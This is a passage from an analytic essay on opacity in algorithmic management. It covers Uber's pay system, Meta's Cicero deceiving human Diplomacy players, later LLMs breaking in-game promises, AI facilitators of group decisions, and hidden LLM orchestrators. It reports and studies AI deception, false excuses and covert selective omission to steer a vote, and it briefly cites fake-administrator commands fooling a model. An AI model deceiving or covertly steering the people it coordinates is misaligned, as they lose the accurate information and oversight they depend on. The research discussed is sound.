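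Uber denies the central charge, saying in a radio report carried by WYSU (2023) that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and does not consider their acceptance rates, total earnings or past trips. But in February 2024 its chief executive told investors that the company was working on "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences and behaviour. Both statements could be true if the system sets the price of a trip without considering the driver and then chooses who gets the offer. That would answer a complaint about fares, but Dubal's complaint is about hourly earnings. Kala's finding that pay became more personalised is harder to reconcile with Uber's denial.

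The evidence for the simplest version of Dubal's theory is mixed. If the system paid drivers as little as they would accept, one might expect those who refused the most trips to have done best. But in Binns and colleagues' data, the drivers whose pay held up or rose had accepted slightly more trips than the others. The difference was small, and drivers who accepted more trips may have spent less time waiting.

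A broad ban could also do some damage, because Dubal's definition includes pay that varies with location and demand. It might stop a platform from paying more for unpopular trips, which is the most obvious alternative to hiding their destinations. A narrower rule could allow pay to depend on the trip but not on the driver's history, though it would leave open the harder problem of how a platform may choose which drivers to offer the good trips.

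Some economists also doubt that drivers always gain from knowing how their pay works. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) models drivers who decide how far to go into town in search of passengers, and a platform that decides whether to explain how demand affects pay. In this model, withholding the explanation makes drivers better off on average, but some of them lose. A union representing all drivers could reasonably disagree with some of its members about whether to demand the pay formula.

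### What drivers learned by comparing notes

Uber's drivers had no foreman to ask and seldom met company staff after being recruited, so they explained much of the system to each other on forums. They posted screenshots of surge maps and of messages from Uber, and compared what the app showed drivers with what it showed passengers. A screenshot is also some proof of what the company offered, and that kind of evidence would undo the private pay schemes in Halac and colleagues' model. Some drivers kept their own records. One near Austin lost about half his pay for a trip after the passenger complained about the route. He sent Uber dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn, and Uber gave the money back.

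British drivers who could no longer see the fare started asking passengers what they had paid. One driver reported earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. Uber's ban on asking stopped them from getting this information. Even without the ban, drivers could have learned little about other trips from one answer, because Uber's share varied so much. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft gave people very different prices for identical trips, so passengers can't rely on one another's fares either.

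Drivers who compare a few screens can find a difference without learning its cause. The radio report described two brothers who both drove for Uber and saw different pay for nearly identical jobs. The system might have judged them differently or been running a price test, or one brother might have qualified for a bonus. A driver at the British workshop was similarly uncertain after he turned down two trips and then got no offers for a while. He wondered whether the system was withholding trips from him or there was just no work, and he felt pressure to accept the next offer whatever it paid.

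Pooled records can rule out some of these explanations because chance differences tend to average out over many trips. For a campaign in Colorado, 45 drivers used the *FairFare* tool to combine records of 76,625 rides. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which $7.44, or 30%, went to fees. No driver could have worked out that average from her own trips. The results helped shape the state's disclosure law.

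Talking to each other helped Uber's drivers much more than it helped the Maven labellers, because each driver had some of the relevant information in their own offers and payments. But drivers could not learn passengers' fares from each other once Uber had removed them from the app. To get the fares, they needed a legal right to Uber's records and an organisation persistent enough to enforce that right through complaints and lawyers. Even then, the fare data for the year before dynamic pricing were unusable, because Uber had changed what its system recorded in that field. The study came out more than two years after the new prices began, and drivers had accepted a great many trips by then without knowing its findings.

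The pooled records don't contain the formula either. People at Uber decided to hide the destination in 2015 and the passenger's fare in 2023. It is harder to tell whether anyone intended a difference between two drivers' offers, because software that learns from data can treat people differently in ways that nobody at the company chose or noticed. Finding out would require access to the system, or at least a record of the candidate drivers for each trip and what the system would have paid each of them.

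Drivers have now taken what they learned to court. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International, which runs the *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* campaign, sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The organisation claims that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It also alleges that the pay system broke privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). To test the figure for lost pay, the court will have to estimate what the same drivers would have earned under the old rates, a comparison Binns and colleagues could not make from the drivers' records alone.

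## Cicero's private talks with rival players

Cicero, an AI that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, held private conversations in English with six rivals at once and tried to persuade them. Uber's dispatch system, by comparison, hides drivers' offers from one another but does not try to persuade anyone. Researchers have since used Meta's records of the games to compare what Cicero told each rival.

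Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of a European power shortly before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds more than half of them wins. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players. Then all players reveal their orders, one for each army or fleet, at the same moment. A lone unit can rarely take a defended place, so players ask each other for support. Promises are not binding, and a player can promise the same fleet's support to both sides of a war.

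### How Cicero chose its words

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system with two main parts. One planned moves, and the other was a language model that Meta had trained on messages from about 40,000 games between people. They worked together like this:

1. Cicero predicted every other player's orders from the board and from its own conversation with that player.
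2. It chose the orders that would serve it best if those predictions were right.
3. For each player it wrote to, it paired its own orders with the orders it wanted from that player, limited to ones the player might plausibly give. Bakhtin and colleagues call this pair an intent.
4. The language model drafted messages to fit the intent. In an example from Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people*, a plan for England to support France into Burgundy produces a polite request to England for that support.
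5. Filters threw out drafts that were nonsense, didn't fit the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and when the talks ended it played the latest version.

Cicero had to keep track of what each player knew. If it planned an attack on Italy in private messages with Austria, the Italian player could not see them. Cicero therefore predicted Italy's moves from the board and its own conversation with Italy, and expected Italy to act without knowing about the attack.

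Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told them which games included an AI. Over 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored 25.8% on average and its opponents 12.4%. Seven equal players would each average about 14.3%. Cicero came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Players had only five minutes to talk each turn, which probably suited a program better than people.

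### The promise about the North Sea

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report finding a game in the transcripts in which Cicero, playing France, made incompatible promises to two players. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. According to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, Germany and England were both human players, and Cicero had proposed the plan to Germany. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

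Unlike the Maven labellers, England could have learned the truth from Germany, which knew it and could write to England privately. But Germany stood to gain from England's ignorance. Being able to talk to each other protects people only if someone who knows the truth is willing to share it.

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said it would "never intentionally backstab". Park and colleagues call the North Sea exchange premeditated deception, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before making its promise to England.

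Meta's method of keeping Cicero honest had several gaps that could have let such a promise through. An intent covered only Cicero and the person it was writing to, so the check on a message to England did not cover what Germany was going to do. A promise to help *if* somebody attacks also doesn't contradict any particular order. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year had little to do with what Cicero would then decide. The language model also made mistakes. Experts judged about 93% of its unfiltered drafts consistent with the plan, and in a separate test the filter caught 65% of mismatches.

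Bakhtin and colleagues also report that Cicero considered only the current turn when reasoning about dialogue, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship later. It is therefore doubtful that Cicero planned a false alliance, as "premeditated" implies. England was still misled, and Park and colleagues define deception as a regular pattern of creating false beliefs for some purpose other than truth, whether or not there is a conscious intention. They also found other cases. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.

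### From an honest message to a betrayal

Even if Cicero made no mistakes, a message that matched its plan when written could be false by the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to stay out of the English Channel and tells England so. Germany then offers to help with an attack. Cicero recalculates, finds that it would now do better in the Channel, and moves there.

Its earlier words had some influence on its choice, but not much. Cicero picked the orders *a* with the highest value of

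*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is how well it expected to do, *τ*(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation, and *λ* is 0.003. Suppose that *u* is an expected share of the final score, and that keeping a promise is worth 0.20 and breaking it 0.22. Suppose also that people who have made such a promise keep it 90% of the time and break it in this way 5% of the time. Keeping the promise then comes to about 0.200 and breaking it to about 0.211, so Cicero breaks it. With these probabilities, it would do so for any gain of more than about 0.9 percentage points.

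Cicero could still have warned England, but a warning would have spoiled the attack, and a filter was there to block messages that would hurt Cicero's own play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls that when it decided to turn on someone, all its drafts were honest about the attack. The filter rejected every draft, and Cicero stopped writing to that player.

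When Cicero made a move that would upset a player it was still trying to keep as an ally, it often began the next turn by apologising and saying that it would have changed its orders if it had seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from human players, who often say such things after failing to reply. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it on the same person twice. Meta's checks compared messages with planned moves, so they didn't cover this false claim about the past.

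Meta's designers built the filter to stop Cicero from telling its enemies where it would attack. Cicero therefore withheld information partly by design, although no person chose which messages to hold back.

### Did the talking help?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's skill at persuasion from its skill at moving pieces. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, gave Cicero the other seats, and told the players they would face an AI. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. Comparing results by country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres and people finished with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

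To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their intended orders before the talks began, then looked for suggestions that changed those orders. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played one another, and only three of them could send messages. Sending the most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

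Most of Cicero's success therefore seems to have come from its moves. But copies of Cicero may not respond to messages as people do, and the human players knew a machine was at the table. They told 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to one another. The league players, who took it for a person, may have been easier to persuade. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that, in games between people, players who discussed their moves more gained more supply centres in that game year (a correlation of 0.24), as did those who passed on news about third parties (0.18). These correlations are weak, and players who are doing well may simply have more to negotiate about.

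Cicero also broke fewer explicit commitments than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues' software found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, and only 7.1% of other people's. The players were poor judges of lies, and some may have distrusted anything they took for a machine. About half of the broken commitments the software flagged were false alarms. It also checked only for specific moves, so it would have missed a false offer of alliance or a warning that Cicero never sent.

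### Later language models

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) described the board to the models in text and let them message all players or only those they chose. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6. The lowest score was 29.4.

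For four models, Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out promises from eight games each and check them against the orders that followed. The models broke these shares of their promises:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack the other player | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
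| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required little sacrifice. Error could explain the high rates of broken support promises just as well, because the models found support orders difficult and often gave invalid ones. Keeping a promise not to attack takes much less skill, so the difference between Gemini's 18.9% and Kimi's 49.3% is better evidence that some models are more willing to betray other players.

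Good relationships with other players were not always an advantage. Other players stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even as its army grew. o3 scored about the same as Kimi-K2 when messages were allowed, but 3.1 points higher without them. Duffy and colleagues think its good relationships may have made it less likely to take territory from its allies.

In another experiment, one model was put in a hopeless position and told to win over its enemies by a particular method. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and commands from a fake administrator worked in 31%. Mistral-Small played all the enemies, so the result shows how easily one small model could be fooled, but it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

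Language models also make separate deals with each rival. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a private diary entry in which a model lists a truce with England, a non-aggression deal with Germany and Italy's cooperation, and concludes that it had "successfully managed all other powers". Such deals don't necessarily conflict, and a good human player would want all three.

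*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises in which each model announced an action before choosing one. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini only 50%. Rivals accordingly rated Gemini's recent signals highly credible only 21% of the time, compared with just over half the time for the other two. A Gemini model was the most reliable of four in Duffy and colleagues' games but the least reliable of three in these crises. The model versions and rules differed between the two studies, but a deployer would still be unwise to judge a coordinator's honesty by which company made the model.

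### From the board to the workplace

Diplomacy gives an AI more reason to betray people than most workplaces do. Only one player can win outright, and everyone expects to be betrayed eventually. The league also hid players' usernames, so people whom Cicero had betrayed in one game could not avoid it in the next. In a workplace, a night shift that discovered the Saturday trick would still be dealing with the same coordinator on Monday and could stop believing it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published in 2022, found that AI players that punished partners for breaking agreements greatly reduced the advantage of breaking them. Punishment works only when the betrayed party finds out. An invasion makes betrayal obvious in Diplomacy, but the night shift might never learn that the day shift had asked for a bonus.

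A coordinator and its workers also share some goals. The furniture maker and both its shifts want the orders to go out on time. But their interests conflict over the bonus, which either the firm keeps or the workers get, and there the coordinator's position is closer to Cicero's. It may even be stronger, because a coordinator assigns the workers' tasks and can be the only link between them, while Cicero was one of seven players who could all write to one another.

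Like Cicero in Diplomacy, an AI that coordinates a human team has private channels and a model of each listener. It needs to estimate what each worker already knows, or it will bore experienced workers and confuse new ones. It could use the same estimate to predict which omissions nobody is likely to notice.

A firm could also copy Cicero's filter, which blocked messages likely to hurt its position in the game, without meaning any harm. If the furniture maker told its coordinator not to send anything likely to raise costs, that instruction alone could lead to the Saturday trick. Someone who checked the messages one at a time would find nothing wrong. To notice the trick, she would have to read both shifts' channels side by side, as Park and colleagues did with England's and Germany's.

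Knowing what the coordinator was planning would also help an auditor. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) looks for deception in Diplomacy by comparing the moves a player proposes with the moves Cicero predicts the player will make. A workplace has no such well-defined set of moves, so an auditor would need the firm to have kept a record of the coordinator's plans as well as its messages.

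## Human groups assisted or managed by a language model

Cicero competed against the people it talked to. A coordinator with no stake in the outcome might instead help a group use what its members already know, which groups often fail to do on their own.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each member, so the group together still had all eight.

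Candidate A won in 83% of the 18 groups whose members had full information, but in only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information, even though all the students knew that their colleagues might have read different things. Discussion could also make the mistake more common. In a version that made candidate B look best, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus gave two reasons why a fact that only one person knows often goes unmentioned. The first is that a fact has more chances to come up when several people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The second is that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. The students had handed in their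 reading before the discussion and had to rely on memory, so their task was harder than a meeting where people can look at their notes.

Across 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much they discussed the facts that only one member had, not on how much they discussed the rest.

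### A hiring committee with an AI in the chat

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help groups make decisions. It put 414 people into 138 groups of three, and each group discussed three candidates for a professorship in an online chat. Each candidate had ten ratings, for things like teaching and publications. Everyone could see four of these, and each member had two more that nobody else could see. The participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

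| Exceptional ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen only by the first member | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seen only by the second member | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Seen only by the third member | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The ratings each member saw at the start favored A for the first member, B for the second and C for the third. The members had to share their ratings to find out that A was best. Each earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for A.

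A third of the groups had no AI facilitator. In another third, each member had their own facilitator, whose messages the other members could not see. Each remaining group had one facilitator that wrote to everyone in the group. Both arrangements exist outside the laboratory. People take their own AI assistants into meetings, and products such as Claude Tag put a shared assistant in a team's workspace.

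The facilitator could send three kinds of message:

- a summary of the ratings that people had mentioned for each candidate;
- a nudge to someone who had contributed little;
- a "devil's advocate" message, which argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

After new messages appeared in the chat, GPT-5 scored how helpful each kind of message it could send would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words. If somebody posted in the meantime, the system threw the message away and started again with the latest conversation.

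The facilitator was not told which candidate was best and had nothing to gain from the choice. It received a rating only when someone mentioned it. The shared facilitator could also see which kinds of rating each member had, such as mentorship and teaching, so it could ask the right person. But it was instructed never to mention which information was private. This selective disclosure was deliberate, and it withheld useful information, because members who knew who had which ratings could have asked one another for them.

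| | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that voted unanimously for A | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Private ratings of A disclosed, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Groups in which all three members had seen enough to prefer A | 15 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 19 of 46 |

Both kinds of facilitator clearly helped, but with 46 groups in each condition, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Only the shared facilitator significantly increased the number of private ratings members disclosed, compared with no AI. The shared and private facilitators did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that a shared one is better at getting members to share facts.

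It is unclear why the groups with private facilitators did just as well without sharing much more. They repeated publicly known ratings about half as often as unaided groups, after allowing for how much they talked. That may have helped, since Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch to the better option when nobody repeated facts everyone already knew.

The groups' votes suggest another explanation, which is that most of the improvement seems to have come from how groups used their information, and little from having more of it. Among the unaided groups, 60% voted correctly when all three members had seen enough to prefer A, and 25% did when only one member had. If the 46 groups with a shared facilitator had voted correctly at the same rates as unaided groups with equally informed members, about 17 would have been right, but 26 were. The same calculation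 gives about 15 for the groups with private facilitators, and again 26 were right. The subgroups in these comparisons are small.

The groups with an AI sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A, so a facilitator that persuaded one doubter to join a correct majority would have raised the score without spreading any facts. This help would matter less in a firm where a majority vote is enough.

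Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on all eight questions about its usefulness, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference was in how much people felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member", and another wanted everyone to get the same messages. Earlier research had found that private nudges work better than public ones, so a deployer might still have reason to tell someone privately that she has been too quiet. In this experiment, though, private messages did not improve accuracy.

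### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, by Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research, reports a larger experiment with less encouraging results, which also compared an AI facilitator with a human one. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts, Eldoron had the best balance of good and bad points, but the facts each member received favoured Myloria.

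There were 281 groups. Some had no help, and others saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. A third set had a sixth participant as facilitator, and a fourth had GPT-4o in that role. Both kinds of facilitator were instructed to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities beyond what the group mentioned.

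| | No help | Opening message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about 2.9 more facts than unaided groups and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The most talkative members contributed no more than before, but the quietest contributed more, most likely because GPT-4o asked members by name for their facts. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants appreciated the reminder, but one felt "singled out", and on average people found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator. Its messages were also longer, at 79 words compared with nine for the human facilitators.

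The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron are small enough to be due to chance, so none of the three kinds of help improved decisions. In most groups with GPT-4o, members had mentioned enough for Eldoron to win on a simple count of good and bad points, but fewer than a quarter of the groups chose it. Facts about Myloria seem to have influenced the choice more. A one-point change in Myloria's score was associated with almost twice as large a shift in the choice between the two cities as a one-point change in Eldoron's. Perhaps people who initially preferred Myloria kept judging new facts in its favour. A coordinator that gives everyone every fact can still leave a group with the wrong answer if the facts arrive after people have made up their minds.

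Several differences could explain why Córdova and colleagues got a better result. Their facilitator used a newer model, chose when to intervene and argued against early agreement, while GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it. Their task was also easier. One member favoured the right candidate from the start, the participants knew exactly how to count the ratings, and they earned a bonus for getting the answer right. Alsobay's participants had to weigh pleasant residents against high humidity, and they received a flat fee. Giving the newer facilitator to groups choosing between Eldoron and Myloria would help separate the effect of the AI from that of the task.

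### Which people is the AI better than?

The human facilitators in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment were other participants from the same recruitment site, with no special training. GPT-4o was better than they were at getting facts out of a group. The comparison is fair for meetings chaired by a volunteer, but a professional facilitator might do much better. American facilitators typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, so most meetings don't have one.

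People differ greatly in how well they do this job. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Ben Weidmann, Yixian Xu and David Deming had each of 249 leaders lead six teams of human followers and six of AI followers. The followers held private clues to a puzzle, such as why a machine had broken down. Because each leader worked with several teams, the researchers could separate the leader's influence from the followers'.

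Differences between leaders accounted for half of the variation in human teams' results. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The weaker leaders' answers were close to guesses, as if they had learned little from their teams. Good leaders asked more questions, which is similar to GPT-4o's habit of asking people by name, and their team members took more turns in the conversation. Talking more did not make someone a better leader. The leaders also made the final decision, so unlike a facilitator that leaves the decision to the group, they could act on a fact without persuading anyone else of it.

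A firm may therefore gain a lot by replacing a poor human coordinator with an AI, but lose by replacing a good one. An experiment's average result is little help in working out which case applies to a firm's own staff.

### From facilitator to manager

A facilitator helps with a discussion that people could have without it, but a manager also decides who should do what, and workers may have little choice but to listen. Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which an AI manager coordinated human workers. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that the AI improved the teams' performance through communication alone.

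That is the closest experimental evidence to an AI running a human team, but Agachan and colleagues describe it in one sentence. They do not give the task, the number of workers or the size of the improvement, or say whether the workers knew their manager was an AI. The sentence supports the claim that an AI manager can help human workers by messaging them, but it does not show how much of the help came from passing on facts and how much from encouragement or better timing.

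Agachan and colleagues tested the effect of letting a manager reject work as well as comment on it, using teams made up entirely of language models. Two teams each wrote a report on each of 43 laptops. The first team's manager could send work back for revision up to twice, while the second team's manager could only comment. The first team's reports contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and a panel of AI judges found them slightly less useful. The first team's initial drafts had no more hedging than the second team's reports, so the extra hedging came from revision, when the writers mostly kept their text but softened its claims.

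Human workers may not react this way, and Agachan and colleagues suspect that the problem is specific to teams in which the manager and the writer are both language models. If people did react this way, a coordinator that kept asking for revisions would get increasingly vague reports of its workers' findings and pass that vagueness on to everyone else.

In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines what workers need from AI in different roles, workers who had dealt with managerial AI reported that it displaced conversations through which people had learned their jobs and corrected mistakes. A short experiment would probably miss this problem. Managers regarded refusing the AI's directions as a disruption to other people's work, while workers often judged the directions by their effect on their own immediate task. Workers also suspected that the system might be assigning good and bad jobs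 unevenly, and wanted a way to check and challenge how it assigned them.

A worker who sees only her own assignments can't check whether work is divided fairly, just as an Uber driver can't check whether other drivers get better trips. The AI coordinator could help by telling her who is waiting for her work and how it has divided the unpopular jobs. But workers would still need somewhere to discuss its decisions with each other. Colleagues who settled a delivery problem by phone also learned something about each other's work, and a correct instruction from an AI doesn't replace that.

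### A coordinator that prefers candidate B

In both facilitation experiments, the members talked to one another in a shared chat. The AI could add messages but could not stop members from reading each other's. It had no aim of its own and no facts that the group lacked. An AI coordinator in a firm, by contrast, might carry every message between workers, have read documents that they have not, and have instructions to keep costs down.

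Suppose the three members of the hiring committee could not talk to one another and had to send their ratings to a coordinator, which would send each of them a private summary. Suppose also that the coordinator wanted B to get the job. It could tell the first and third members about the second member's two exceptional ratings for B, and pass on nothing else. Each member would then count the following exceptional ratings:

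| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The second member now prefers B, and the other two have B tied for first. If the coordinator truthfully told them that a colleague favoured B, that might be enough for them to choose it. Nobody would have heard anything false, and each summary could include everything its reader sent in, so no reader would find her own facts missing.

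A shared summary would make the omission much easier to spot. The first member would see that her exceptional ratings for A's mentorship and teaching were missing, and could object in front of the others. This is a stronger reason to use shared messages than the higher ratings participants gave them. But shared messages protect only the facts that someone in the group supplied. If the coordinator had read a glowing reference for A and had not mentioned it, no member would know that anything was missing, even if its messages were shared.

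Neither facilitation experiment measured whether people notice when an AI leaves something out. Researchers could adapt Córdova and colleagues' hiring task to test this by routing every message through the AI, giving it a reason to prefer candidate B, and comparing private summaries with shared ones. They would also need groups with an impartial coordinator that dropped the same number of facts at random, to see whether people can tell biased omissions from random ones. After the vote, they could ask each member what she thought she had not been told. Telling some groups at the start that each candidate had ten ratings would test a simple safeguard, because a member who had received only seven would know to ask for the other three.

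## Teams of language models under a hidden coordinator

The hiring committees and the groups choosing a host city could read everything their members posted in the chat. Researchers who use language models in place of people can put a coordinator between the workers without telling them, read what each agent writes in private, and repeat the same meeting hundreds of times. Developers call the coordinating agent in such a team the orchestrator.

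### A boss the workers don't know about

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared three kinds of team. Each team had five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with fixed names and personalities.

- In teams with a visible leader, everyone knew which agent was in charge, and it sent out summaries of the discussion under its own name.
- In teams with an invisible orchestrator, that agent edited the team's messages and sent them round again. They reached the workers as a notice that "Team policy has been updated", and the workers' instructions described each of them as "an equal team member".
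- Flat teams had no leader, and nobody edited anything.

The leader and the orchestrator stepped in only at turns Fukui had fixed in advance. Fukui also gave some teams of each kind a long list of ethical principles and told them to check every reply against it.

In 180 of the 365 sessions, the agents played people living in a building run by an automated system. Over 15 turns, the system ordered them to reveal sexual secrets, punish one another and finally choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. In the other 185 sessions, the team reviewed a software specification. The specification contained three planted mistakes in 125 of those sessions.

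Agents could speak to everyone, whisper to particular agents or write a private monologue that only the researcher could read. Fukui's main measure was a "Dissociation Index", which goes up when a team withdraws into monologue while its language becomes more guarded:

dissociation = *z*(monologue) + *z*(protective words) − *z*(sexual words)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a team differs from the average of all teams. Among teams given the ethical principles, the index averaged 0.65 with an invisible orchestrator, −0.08 in flat teams and −0.34 with a visible leader. Teams with an invisible orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than those with a visible leader (95% interval 0.48 to 1.55).

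The differences between roles were larger:

| Role (teams with ethical principles) | Share of actions that were monologue | Words spoken to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 1,433 |
| Workers under a visible leader | 5.4% | 1,238 |
| Invisible orchestrator | 43.7% | 981 |
| Workers under an invisible orchestrator | 11.2% | 1,143 |
| Members of flat teams | 6.1% | 1,336 |

The orchestrator's share of monologue was 3.56 standard deviations higher than its own workers' share, a very large effect. The workers' share was 0.50 standard deviations higher than that of members of flat teams, a moderate effect. Workers under an invisible orchestrator also differed much more from one another.

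### What the monologue measures

A simpler explanation for the orchestrator's silence is that its instructions included the sentence "Your statements are not directly visible to members." An agent told this has little reason to address the team, whatever state it is in. Fukui could have tested this explanation by hiding the orchestrator's role while letting it talk openly as an ordinary member.

The result for the workers is smaller but more convincing, because their instructions were identical to those in flat teams. However, the workers also received notices of policy changes, which flat teams did not. In a story about an authority that keeps issuing orders, another official notice could change how agents behave even if they knew who had written it. A team whose known leader sent the same notices would have separated the effect of the notices from the effect of hiding their author. Fukui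 searched the workers' text for words such as "manipulated" and "behind the scenes", and found no sign that any of them suspected an orchestrator.

The dissociation index is also hard to interpret. Fukui reports a second index, the "Collective Pathology Index", which reverses the signs on protective and sexual words, so using more protective words worsens a team's score on the first index and improves it on the second. Adding the two indices cancels the word counts and leaves twice the monologue score. Teams with an invisible orchestrator and ethical principles averaged 0.65 on the dissociation index and 1.08 on the second. Their high dissociation score came entirely from monologue, which was about 0.87 standard deviations above the overall average, while the word counts lowered the score by about 0.22. By the table's figures, the orchestrator alone wrote about half of the extra monologue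 compared with teams that had a visible leader, and about two-thirds compared with flat teams.

Calling this "dissociation", a psychiatric term for detachment from one's own thoughts or surroundings, goes well beyond the evidence. The agents were writing in character in a frightening story, and a model can write a fearful monologue without feeling fear. Fukui acknowledges that the "internal states" are keyword measures rather than clinical conditions, and that nobody systematically checked the keywords against human judgement. The study's registered plan also did not include the comparisons between roles.

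In the software review, every team found at least one planted mistake, and each mistake was found in at least 98% of sessions. Fukui concludes that a hidden orchestrator can distort agents' internal states in ways that checking their work would miss. But the distress and the good work came from different tasks, and the review was too easy to reveal a moderate loss of quality. The keyword scoring was also loose. It found matches in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted mistakes, though only about half as many. The quality of a weaker model's work might decline more. In 26 pilot sessions with Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that found any mistake fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds.

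Fukui's measures don't record what the orchestrator cut or changed when it edited messages. The study is therefore more about hidden authority than missing facts, and it was the researcher who hid the authority. Still, the study reveals a practical problem, since workers can't dispute an edit they don't know was made.

### When the manager punishes in secret

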